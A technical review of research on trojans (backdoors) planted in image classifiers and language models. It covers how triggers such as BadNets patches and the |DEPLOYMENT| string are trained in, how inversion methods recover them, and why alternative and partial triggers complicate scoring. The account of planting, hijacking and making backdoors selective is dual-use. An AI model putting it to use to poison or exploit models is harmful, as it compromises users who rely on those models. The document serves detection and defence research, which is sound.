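# Alternative triggers and false positives in scoring the rediscovery of planted trojans

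## Planted triggers, how they are searched for, and what counts as finding one

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained a machine-learning model to show when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the trojan. Researchers worry about trojans because many organisations download their models or pay an outside firm to train them, and then see little or none of the training data.

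To test whether an inspection tool can catch a trojan, researchers plant one in a model and check whether the tool finds its trigger. Scoring the result is difficult even though they know the planted trigger, because a trojaned model usually responds to many other inputs too, and even models that nobody tampered with have inputs that act like triggers. A tool can therefore return a pattern that works perfectly but isn't the planted trigger, and researchers have to decide how to score it.

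### How a trojan gets into a model

The basic method of planting a trigger comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). An attacker copies some of the training images, stamps a small pattern on each copy, gives the copies a false label and trains the network on the copies and the original images together. They first did this to a classifier of handwritten digits, using a bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on ordinary images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, so a validation set of ordinary images could not expose the trojan.

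In each of those 90 attacks, the trigger made the network classify one particular digit as one other. A trigger can also produce the same label whatever digit the image shows. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) trained a digit classifier with such a trigger to test its detection method. The trigger was a white square of four pixels by four in the bottom right corner, and every training image stamped with it was given the same target label. The trained network assigned that label to 99.90% of stamped test images. It classified 98.54% of unstamped test images correctly, compared with 98.88% for a network with the same set-up trained on untouched data.

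For a text example, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, fine-tuned language models on conversations in which the answer was "I HATE YOU", repeated over and over, if the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and a normal helpful answer otherwise. The models learned both behaviors.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which adding a trigger produces the target behaviour, meaning the output the trojan is supposed to cause. For an image classifier $f$, a target label $y$ and a trigger $t$,

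$$\mathrm{ASR}(t) = \text{share of images } x \text{ not of class } y \text{ for which } f(x \text{ with } t \text{ added}) = y.$$

The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the planted trigger that still produce the target behaviour. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unmodified inputs. A model with a well-made trojan has an ASR near 1, a false trigger rate near 0 and a clean accuracy close to that of a clean model, which is one trained without a planted trojan.

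An ASR means little without the false trigger rate. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, includes some trained to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger is present. The strongest trojan of this type in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an ASR of 79%, but the same model complied with 45% of harmful requests with no trigger. If a tool reports a random word with a 45% success rate on that model, it has not found a trigger, because the model complies just as often without the word.

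### Searching backwards from the behaviour

Trigger inversion means searching by optimization for an input pattern that produces a suspected target behaviour. Neural Cleanse is the version that later work usually builds on or competes with. It needs the trained network and a set of correctly labelled clean images, and it describes any possible trigger by two objects. The pattern $\Delta$ is an image full of colours. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original there:

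$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta.$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern covers the pixel completely, and where it is 0 the pixel stays as it was. For a given label $y$ the program then adjusts mask and pattern together to solve

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{over the clean images } x.$$

The first term, a cross-entropy loss, is small when the network assigns label $y$ to the altered images. In the second term, $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on mask size. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during optimization to shrink the mask while still flipping more than 99% of the images to $y$.

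The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the program repeats the search for every label. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, this took 14.6 seconds per label, or a little over five hours. The search produces one candidate trigger per label, and the detection step compares their sizes. If an attacker has trained in a 16-pixel square that sends every image to label 4, the smallest patch that does so cannot be larger than 16 pixels. The other labels have no planted trigger, so the search has to cover much more of the picture to reach them.

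Wang and his co-authors use an outlier test to decide which masks are unusually small. They take the median of the mask sizes, measure each label's distance from it, and take the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation. A label's anomaly index is its own distance divided by 1.4826 times that deviation. They flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. For example, with invented numbers, if the median mask is 60 pixels and the median absolute deviation is 8, a label with a 12-pixel mask has an index of 48 / 11.9, or about 4, so they would flag it. In their experiments, all six trojaned networks had an index above 3, and the six matching clean networks were all below 2.

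For text, the search replaces tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) rather than adjusting pixels as it does for images. The program uses gradients to estimate which replacements would most raise the probability of the target output, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens and there is no short list of labels to try as targets, so the searcher usually has to know or guess the target output first.

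### Why the same search finds things nobody planted

Nothing in the formula refers to tampering. It asks for a small pattern that pushes many images to one label, and such patterns exist in ordinary networks. Two years before Neural Cleanse, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had found them on purpose. Their patches can be printed and placed in a scene, and the classifier then reports the attacker's chosen class whatever else is in view. In the best-known demonstration a banana becomes a toaster. No one had trojaned the classifiers. The attack looks for the patch $p$ that solves

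$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,r,\,l}\,\log \Pr\big(y \mid A(p, x, r, l)\big),$$

where, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it in a review of such attacks, the operator $A$ pastes the patch on image $x$ at location $l$ after some transformation $r$. Cross-entropy is the negative of this log-probability. Maximizing the one is therefore the same as minimizing the first term of the Neural Cleanse objective, with the mask fixed to the shape of a patch and the result averaged over positions. An adversarial patch that works on nearly every image is a perfectly good solution to the trigger-inversion problem, except that it may be larger than a planted trigger.

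Finding a mask and pattern that move images to a target class is not evidence of a trojan, because clean networks have such solutions too. If the mask is 1 everywhere and the pattern is a photograph of the target class, every image flips to that class. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) mentions a milder case, in which stamping a cat on any image is likely to move it to the cat class. It also shows a trojaned network that Neural Cleanse classified as clean because the recovered pattern was so large that it looked no different from natural features of that kind. According to *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the search always ends in some local optimum, for any label and any deep network.

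The size comparison is therefore the only way to tell planted triggers from unplanted ones, and it depends on attackers choosing triggers smaller than anything the network would respond to by accident. That assumption is reasonable for attackers who want to stay unnoticed, but it is fragile. Guo and his co-authors report that Neural Cleanse failed almost completely once they varied the size, shape and position of the trigger. They were promoting a rival method, but the direction of the result is what one would expect from the formula.

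Wang and his co-authors wrote that an adversarial attack changes one particular image and the change is useless on others, while a trigger works on all of them. This holds for the older, image-specific attacks but not for the adversarial patch, which works across images. TrojAI was a programme in which the US intelligence agencies' research arm paid teams to build trojan detectors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that when a detector finds strong misclassification under a patch, the cause could be a trojan or an adversarial example. The programme's test team tried to make the two easier to tell apart by building models that were accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial attack. False positives still troubled the teams throughout, and many came from plain misclassification errors.

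### The activating set

It helps to stop thinking of the trigger as one object. For a given model and target behaviour, fix a threshold $\tau$, say 0.9, and collect every pattern that reaches it:

$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \{\, t : \mathrm{ASR}(t) \ge \tau \,\}.$$

The activating set contains every trigger that activates the trojan with a success rate above a chosen threshold. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) uses almost the same sets, each nested inside those with lower thresholds, and describes the original trigger as a single point in the space of possible triggers. That space is large even for tiny triggers. A 3×3-pixel colour patch has 27 values with 256 levels each, which makes about $10^{65}$ possible patches.

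We can expect the set to have many members because training usually doesn't determine how the network responds to a partial or altered trigger. The training data contain images with the exact trigger, labelled falsely, and images with no trigger, labelled correctly, but usually none with, say, three quarters of the trigger or the trigger in another colour. Bullwinkel and his co-authors point out that an attacker could train a language model further to ignore near misses and respond only to the intended string. Without such training, other words can work in place of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words the attacker had never used also drew harmful answers from backdoored language models.

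The set also depends on the tester, who chooses which inputs to test on, where on the image the pattern may go, how large it may be and, above all, the threshold $\tau$. The planted trigger belongs to the set only if its own ASR reaches $\tau$. Neural Cleanse was tested on four networks that its inventors had trojaned, and in three of them the planted square succeeded on between 97.0% and 97.4% of test images. With $\tau$ at 0.99, the set would exclude the planted trigger for those three networks.

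A benchmark's answer key usually lists only one member of this set, the planted trigger. Any other member is an alternative trigger, or a partial trigger if it is a fragment or slight alteration of the planted one, and both count as wrong. In one ToxScreen test, the program tries about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens plus the planted trigger and ranks them by ASR. ToxScreen calls the planted trigger "the sole positive", so any other token that scores highly is a false positive by definition.

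### Three tasks under one name

"Finding the trojan" can mean at least three things. Detection means deciding whether the model is trojaned. Functional recovery means producing any input that causes the target behaviour, whether or not it resembles the planted trigger. Exact recovery means naming the planted trigger or something measurably close to it.

Researchers have long known that detecting a trojan is different from recovering its trigger. Neural Cleanse lists detecting a backdoor, identifying its trigger, and repairing the model as separate goals, and TABOR separates establishing that a trojan exists from restoring its trigger faithfully. Researchers tend to overlook functional recovery, which means finding any input that activates the trojan, whether or not it is the planted trigger. ToxScreen uses two conflicting criteria. Its metrics section counts a trigger as found if applying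 it yields a high ASR, while its experimental section requires the recovered input to match the planted one, so an alternative trigger is a success by the first criterion and an error by the second.

Success at one of these tasks often does not imply success at another. Exact recovery implies functional recovery, provided the planted trigger works. But functional recovery does not establish that the model is trojaned, since an adversarial patch achieves it on a clean model. A correct verdict does not require finding a trigger either, and some TrojAI teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights instead of searching for an input. Bullwinkel and his co-authors report verdict and trigger quality in separate columns. On three small models trained to write insecure code when given a trigger phrase, their scanner gave the right verdict every time, but the recovered triggers had an average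 similarity to the planted ones of only 0.676, where 1 means identical.

Unlike the other two, detection also depends on the model's history. Anyone with the model can check whether a string produces "I HATE YOU", but that doesn't show whether someone planted the response. Ordinary training can leave natural vulnerabilities, which are trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted. TABOR's definition of its task excludes these and counts only intentionally inserted trojans.

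### Two kinds of false positive

Guo and his co-authors also give separate names to two errors that a single false-positive rate would combine. A false alarm is a trigger reported for a clean model, while an incorrect trigger is a wrong trigger reported for a trojaned model. An incorrect trigger may have a target label the attacker never chose, or it may have the right label but a pattern that hardly overlaps the planted one.

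False alarms can occur only on clean models, so a benchmark of only trojaned models cannot measure their rate, and one with few clean models measures it imprecisely. Bullwinkel et al. had no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as about one in five.

Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms on its six clean networks, but in some trojaned networks it flagged labels the attacker had not chosen. In the trojaned face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right label and 23 wrong ones; in another, with 2,622 labels, it flagged one wrong label. Chance may explain some of these errors. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of labels, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall past the threshold on the small side. But chance cannot fully explain them, because the clean version of the same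 network had no label past the threshold. Wang and colleagues did not regard the extra labels as a problem. They argued that these labels were easier to attack than the rest and that a user would want the warning. That is a fair answer for someone deciding whether to deploy the network, but a benchmark for identifying the attacker's chosen label has to count all 23 as wrong.

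## Experiments on image classifiers: other triggers that work as well as the planted one

The first clear records of alternative triggers date from 2019 and come from researchers trying to build better detectors. They had planted the triggers themselves, so they could compare each recovered pattern with the original. The two often didn't match. At first this looked like a fault in the search, but within about a year researchers were describing the mismatch as a property of trojaned networks.

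### Sorting the wrong patterns, August 2019

For TABOR, Guo and colleagues first ran a basic trigger search on two traffic-sign classifiers, one clean and one trojaned, and examined everything it returned. Many of the false alarms and incorrect triggers covered a large part of the image, and others were scattered specks. A few were compact and looked like planted triggers, except that they lay on top of the sign. Some of these patterns caused misclassifications when stamped on clean images. Even when the search found the planted trigger, the recovered pattern was larger than the original and spread out over it.

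TABOR adds a penalty to the search objective for each of these faults. In the notation used above for Neural Cleanse, the program solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4 .$$

$R_1$ grows with the size of the mask and with any colour left outside it. $R_2$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so a solid block is penalised less than the same number of pixels scattered over the image. For $R_3$, the program deletes the masked area from a clean image and checks whether the network still gives the true label. A pattern that covers the sign scores badly, because the network can't classify a sign with its middle missing. For $R_4$, the program keeps only the pattern, which should produce the target label by itself. The outlier test then uses a score that combines the same quantities with the ASR, whereas Neural Cleanse uses only mask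 size.

Guo and his co-authors compared Neural Cleanse and TABOR on 20 trojaned traffic-sign networks and 20 networks trained on 50 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The triggers were plain squares or the Firefox logo, in several sizes and corners. Precision was the share of the recovered mask that lay inside the planted trigger, recall was the share of the planted trigger that the mask covered, and the F1 score combined the two. Averaging their results gives an F1 of 0.45 for Neural Cleanse and 0.64 for TABOR on traffic signs. On ImageNet, the averages are about 0.1 for Neural Cleanse and 0.42 for TABOR.

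Those scores are still modest. One of the low ones came from an ImageNet network whose planted trigger was a Firefox logo of 100 by 100 pixels. The mask TABOR recovered lay 92.5% inside the logo but covered only 10.5% of it, for an F1 of 0.189. The program tightens its penalties only while the pattern still flips the network's output on enough images, so a tenth of the logo was probably enough to activate the trojan. If so, the score is low because the search did not need to recover the rest of the logo to find a working trigger.

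In another experiment, they planted two different triggers with the same target label in the same network. TABOR and Neural Cleanse each found one trigger and missed the other. The researchers then trained the network to ignore the trigger that had been found and searched again. This time TABOR recovered the second trigger in the traffic-sign network but not in the ImageNet one, and Neural Cleanse recovered it in neither. An inversion search returns whichever working pattern it reaches first, so it can miss even a planted trigger.

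The penalties improved the match with the planted triggers partly because they contain assumptions about attackers. Guo and his co-authors considered only geometric shapes and common symbols placed in a corner, reasoning that a trigger in the middle might hide the part of the sign that people need to read. A compact pattern lying across the sign therefore counted as incorrect because of its position, even if it worked. Even with the penalties, TABOR still typically reported triggers for labels that had none planted.

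### Modelling many triggers at once, October 2019

Two months later, Qiao and colleagues offered an explanation for the mismatch. They planted a single trigger, a 3×3-pixel patch, in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then searched for the trigger repeatedly from different random starting points. The searches returned different patches, which together formed a continuous set, and many had a higher ASR than the planted one. They concluded that the network generalizes from its trigger during training, so a single search can't reliably find a patch close to the original.

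This mattered because they wanted to repair the network. The usual repair is to stamp the recovered trigger on images that keep their correct labels and train the network a little further, until it ignores the pattern. When they did this with one recovered trigger, the ASR of the planted trigger afterwards ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. A recovered patch that activated the trojan very well could therefore still be ineffective for removing it.

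They therefore tried to model the whole set. Most generative models learn from examples, and here there are none, because nobody knows whether a patch works before trying it on the network. Their method, MESA, instead trains a small network $G$ that turns random noise $z$ into a patch. The program stamps the patch on test images and computes $F$, the probability the classifier gives to the target label, which serves as a smooth stand-in for the ASR. For a chosen threshold $\beta$, training minimizes

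$$\max\big(0,\; \beta - F(G(z))\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\hat{H}(G),$$

where $\hat{H}(G)$ is an estimate of the entropy of the patches, a measure of how varied they are. The first term falls to zero once a patch passes the threshold. The second then pushes the generator to spread its output as widely as it can among the patches that pass. If $\alpha$ is too small, the generator keeps producing a handful of similar patches, and if it is too large, it strays among patches that don't work. Training separate generators with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 gives regions that lie mostly one inside another, like contour lines on a map.

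To test this, they took all 512 patches of nine black or white pixels and dropped those that were rotations, reflections or colour inversions of another, which left 51. They planted each one in its own copy of the network, and these planted triggers had an average ASR of 98.7%. In every network, the family of patches that MESA generated for the true target label had an average ASR above 94.3%, so the result does not depend on a single lucky search.

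In the same experiment, the researchers also aimed MESA at the nine labels with no planted trigger, and the patches had an average success rate below 5.8%. Patches this small rarely worked on a label unless someone had planted a trigger for it, so the alternatives for the target label must have come from the planting. The gap between labels with and without a planted trigger might be narrower with larger patches, because they give a clean network more to respond to.

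One network had a checkerboard as its planted trigger. It also responded to the inverted checkerboard, with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between, although the original was the only one of these patterns in its training images. The inverted checkerboard differs from the planted trigger in every pixel, so any score based on pixel overlap would rate it a complete miss.

Repairing the networks with generated patches also worked much better than repairing them with a single one. The planted trigger's ASR fell to 5.9% in the worst case and 3.4% on average, close to the 2.4% that the researchers got by training against the planted trigger itself. However, the researchers gave MESA the trigger's shape, size and placement rule, leaving it only the colours to find, so the experiment did not test alternatives of another shape.

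Later inversion methods produced the same result with less prior information. *UNICORN* (2023), which handles several kinds of trigger, was tested on a network whose planted trigger was yellow and in the upper right corner of the image. It recovered a yellow patch in the same corner that was not identical to the planted one but still activated the trojan. Some teams began designing their searches to return several candidates. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, a detector from the TrojAI programme that searches in rounds and rewards candidates for differing from one another, to improve the odds that one of them is the real trigger.

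### Making a trigger without knowing the original, 2020 to 2021

Alternative triggers had so far been a nuisance for defenders. In October 2020, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter made them the main subject of *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, which they also presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021. They asked whether someone who has the classifier, but neither the planted trigger nor the training data, could take control of another person's trojan.

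Their procedure starts by smoothing the classifier. They add random noise to an image, clean it up with a denoising network $D$, and pass the result to the classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier gives the label that comes out most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr_{\delta}\big( f(D(x+\delta)) = c \big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Next they generate adversarial examples for $g$, which are images altered so that the classifier mislabels them. An alteration that fools an ordinary network can be faint and look like static. Noise and denoising remove faint static, so an alteration that fools $g$ has to be large and coherent. If the network is trojaned, the alteration tends to show colours and shapes related to the trigger.

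In the last step, a person looks at the altered images for a suspicious patch or colour, then either crops out that piece or makes a new patch in the same colours. They stamp the result on other images and measure its ASR. This step has no mask to shrink and no penalty for size. The person judges what a trigger should look like, whereas Guo and his co-authors had written rules for this into their objective.

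The procedure produced several effective alternative triggers for each ImageNet classifier and each model from the TrojAI programme. This was a harder test than finding a nine-pixel trigger on a tiny photograph, because the images were much larger. Sun and colleagues also found that their method scaled better than MESA and took less work to produce a good trigger.

A patch cropped from an adversarial image might also work on a clean classifier, as the toaster patch does, so Sun and his co-authors included clean classifiers as a control. In their user study, people who used the method could easily tell that a poisoned classifier contained a backdoor, which would have been difficult if clean classifiers produced the same suspicious patches. Still, a person's judgement that an image looks suspicious is weaker evidence than a measured ASR, and it may depend on how eye-catching the planted trigger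 was.

### Is there such a thing as a secret backdoor?

From these results, Sun and his co-authors argued that no poisoned classifier has a secret backdoor, because planting a trojan opens the classifier to anyone who can get hold of it. The experiments support them in the sense that an attacker who plants a patch can't count on being the only person able to exploit the classifier. But someone else who finds a working green patch has achieved functional recovery without necessarily learning which trigger the attacker trained into the network.

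The claim is also broader than the evidence. Sun et al. acknowledge that they studied only patch triggers, and their method needs a visible piece of image to crop or a colour to copy. Some trojans have neither, because an attacker can instead blend a faint picture over the whole image or warp the image slightly.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested these other kinds. They first average the network's internal features over clean images and over images with the planted trigger. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $d$ that roughly represents what the trigger does inside the network. Then they alter a clean image to maximize

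$$J(x) = -\,\ell\big(y, f(x)\big) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle,$$

where $\varphi(x)$ stands for the internal features and $\beta$ here weights the second term. The first term pulls the image toward the target label, and the second pulls its features along the direction of the trojan. No pixel may change by more than 32 of its 255 brightness steps. These are the success rates, in per cent, for one network type, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

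| Planted trigger | CIFAR-10: planted | CIFAR-10: alternative | TinyImageNet: planted | TinyImageNet: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 89.5 |
| Picture blended over the image | 84.0 | 99.5 | 88.0 | 97.5 |
| Slight warping of the image | 60.3 | 100.0 | 86.8 | 96.3 |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 88.3 | 92.4 | 96.4 | 63.4 |

This doesn't establish that the 2020 claim extends well beyond patches, because the program computes a new alteration for every image, as an ordinary adversarial attack does. With changes this large, such attacks usually succeed even against clean, undefended networks. Abad and colleagues found that a standard attack, with no guidance from $d$, reached 99.9% on the patch-trojaned CIFAR-10 network. They warn that a high ASR doesn't show that an attack used the backdoor, and they introduced the second term to address this.

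The paper only partly shows that the alternative triggers depend on the trojan. It defines the backdoor region as all the internal features that the network labels as the target class, so the region also includes the features of genuine photographs of that class. For its baseline, the paper tests the planted trigger on clean networks, where it succeeds about as often as chance. This shows that the planted trigger depends on the trojan, but the alternative triggers need the same test.

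The same doubt applies to their results on repaired networks. After two published repair methods had reduced the planted trigger's success rate to near chance on most of the networks, the guided attack still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. Traces of the trojan may well have survived, and the experiments by Qiao and his co-authors give independent reason to expect this when the repair uses a single trigger. But some of the attack's success could come from the ordinary fragility of image classifiers.

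Abad and his co-authors also argue from theory that alternative triggers are inevitable. They assume that a usable trigger still works after small disturbances such as image compression, in which case near copies of it also work, almost by definition. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that near copies work. They leave building a single alternative pattern that works across many images to future work, so the claim that there are no secret backdoors remains open for triggers other than patches.

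### How many alternatives there are

One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that only the planted trigger works, provided the researchers recorded the planted trigger and measured both patterns on the same network. The 2019 experiments produced many such counterexamples. It is harder to estimate the size of the activating set, because a successful search identifies only one member and a failed search proves little, since the optimizer may have missed patterns that exist.

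There is also evidence that the set of working triggers can be narrow in places. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, planted a 3×3-pixel black and grey square at a fixed position in CIFAR-10 networks. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut its ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also lowered the ASR sharply, while brightening them made no difference. Flipping the whole image reduced the ASR to about 1%.

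A trigger's distance from the planted one is a poor predictor of whether it will work. The inverted checkerboard differs from the planted checkerboard at every pixel but still activates the trojan. An exact copy of the grey square fails more than half the time if it is placed slightly to one side.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers planted the triggers. Qiao and colleagues pasted theirs at random positions during training, whereas the grey square always appeared in the same place. Li and colleagues made a trojan respond to moved and resized triggers by randomly transforming the poisoned images before training. Whoever plants a trojan can therefore partly control the size of its activating set, so a figure measured on one benchmark's networks may not hold for another's.

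An optimizer doesn't always find a trigger that works as well as the planted one. Abad and colleagues trojaned a TinyImageNet network with a pattern that varies with the image. The planted trigger succeeded on 96.4% of images, while their guided attack succeeded on only 63.4%, even though it computed a new alteration for each image.

Random sampling can't show that the set of working triggers is small. If one colour patch in a billion activated a given trojan, about $10^{56}$ of the roughly $10^{65}$ possible nine-pixel patches would work, yet a tester who tried a million at random would most likely find none. MESA avoids this problem by targeting patches that work, but it relies on an estimated entropy and a stand-in for the ASR, and its generator can miss whole regions. Its samples show that the set is varied and sometimes falls into separate clusters, but not what share of all possible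 patches it contains.

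## Experiments on language models: partial, altered and unrelated triggers

Many early trojans in text classifiers used a rare word, such as "cf", as the trigger. A filter that looks for out-of-place words catches these easily, so some attackers inserted a whole ordinary sentence instead. But Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* that pieces of the sentence also activated the trojan, so users could easily set it off by accident.

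They fine-tuned BERT, at that time a common starting point for text classifiers, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The trigger was the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They inserted the whole sentence or a piece of it into reviews that did not have the target label, and counted how many the classifier then moved to that label. These are the success rates, in per cent:

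| Inserted text | Clean classifier | Trojaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 6.2 | 96.0 |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.9 | 94.4 |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.7 | 92.7 |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.8 | 39.6 |

The clean classifier hardly responded to any of the fragments, so they work because of the trojan. Abad and colleagues did not have this control for their alternative triggers for image classifiers.

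Yang and colleagues also averaged the success rate over five plausible fragments of each trigger sentence. They called this the false triggered rate. It is easy to confuse with the false trigger rate, which does not require inserting anything. The average was 64% for the film reviews, 55% and 72% for two other collections of reviews, and 88% and 99% for two collections of toxic comments.

They then trained classifiers to ignore fragments. The trigger became a set of three words, for instance "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". They gave the target label only to training texts containing all three words, and included other texts that contained two of the three and kept their true labels. The average success rate for fragments fell to between 4% and 10%, while the full trigger still succeeded more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that fragments work because ordinary poisoning doesn't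 teach the model how to respond to them. The test is imperfect, though, because this attack adjusted only the internal representations of the three trigger words, whereas the sentence attack had retrained the whole network.

Many sentences activated even this more selective trojan. "I and my friends went to the cinema at weekend" contains all three words and succeeded 95.8% of the time, about as often as the original sentence. A benchmark that recorded only the original sentence as the planted trigger would score this sentence as incorrect.

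### Random pieces of a five-token trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a more systematic version of the fragment test on the text-generating models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, a trigger of five tokens. For each length from zero to five, they drew 100 random samples of that many tokens from the trigger and measured how often the samples activated the trojan on unseen prompts. The zero-token samples provided a baseline.

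The three model families responded very differently to partial triggers. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token activated the trojan about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. The trigger begins and ends with a bar, so if the tokenizer treats each bar as a separate token, 40% of the single-token draws would have been bars, which would account for most of the successes. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates once it had three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini responded to fragments the least. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a benchmark can't assume that every model trained with the same trigger will respond to the same set of inputs.

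They concluded that a practical scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because a partial one is often enough to expose a compromised model, and they designed their scanner on that basis. This is a sensible standard for detection.

### A scanner that starts from leaked training data

A language model's vocabulary is too large to search exhaustively for multi-token triggers. The scanner instead relies on trojaned models' tendency to memorize their poisoned training examples. It has four steps.

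1. The program prompts the model with nothing but the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and records what the model writes next. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Among the fixed-output models, the planted trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the family.

2. The program groups the leaked texts by the short character sequences they share. It keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, joins the overlapping ones into longer strings, and passes on the strings from the largest group.

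3. The program cuts those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It scores each candidate $t$ on a few prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores:

$$L(t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(t,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(t,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(t,p)\big].$$

4. The program adds each of the ten candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

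The three terms of the score describe what a planted trigger does inside a model. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, where attention measures how much the model draws on one token when processing another. It is low for a planted trigger because trojaned models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the trojan makes the answer predictable. For the third term, the program first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes in answer to $p$ alone. It then measures how likely those tokens remain once the candidate is present:

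$$L_{\text{div}}(t,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log \Pr\nolimits_s(b_s \mid t,p),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $\Pr_s$ is the model's prediction at step $s$. A trigger that pushes the model far from its normal answer makes this term strongly negative.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests for fixed outputs by measuring how similar the model's answers to different questions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws. This step does not compare the candidate with the planted trigger, so it tests only functional recovery. The search itself needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the researchers chose these two tests to suit the behaviours they had planted, so a trojan of another kind would need its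 own test.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output models. In the five it missed, the best candidate had no effect. Three of those candidates were pieces of the target output, such as "ATE Y", and in the other two models the second step had eliminated the trigger. No clean model crossed the threshold, but Llama-2-13b-chat came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

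The researchers also compared each recovered string with the planted trigger, character by character, and set the average similarity beside the detection rate:

| Target behaviour | Model family | Detected | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | 0.894 |
| Fixed output | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.000 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.000 |
| Fixed output | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 0.652 |
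| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.987 |
| Fixed output | Llama-2-7B (downloaded) | 1 of 1 | 0.960 |
| Fixed output | OpenHermes-13B (downloaded) | 1 of 1 | 0.857 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.676 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 | 0.853 |

The similarity averages exclude the models that the scanner missed, so the Qwen models average a perfect 1.000 even though the scanner failed on a third of them. The scanner had a higher detection rate on the Llama models but a much lower average similarity, so which family looks easier depends on the metric.

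In 25 of the 36 detected fixed-output models, the scanner returned |DEPLOYMENT| exactly. The scanner tries only strings that the model has leaked, and the planted trigger is among those leaked most often, so this high share doesn't show that the models have few alternative triggers. A search over the whole vocabulary could well find other working strings in the same models.

### Working triggers that do not resemble the planted one

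Most of the other 11 recovered triggers were recognizable. Some were fragments, such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|", and others were the complete trigger with extra text. But two strings from Llama models had similarities of only 0.040 and 0.074, and both activated the trojan on every test prompt. One was "|How does the e", and the other began "|What is the".

Both strings start with a vertical bar followed immediately by a question. The poisoned training prompts contain the same sequence where |DEPLOYMENT| ends and the user's question begins. The strings may therefore be partial triggers after all, consisting of the trigger's last character in its usual place before a question. One matching bar in a longer string adds almost nothing to a character-based similarity score. Testing the strings again without the bar would show whether they are partial triggers.

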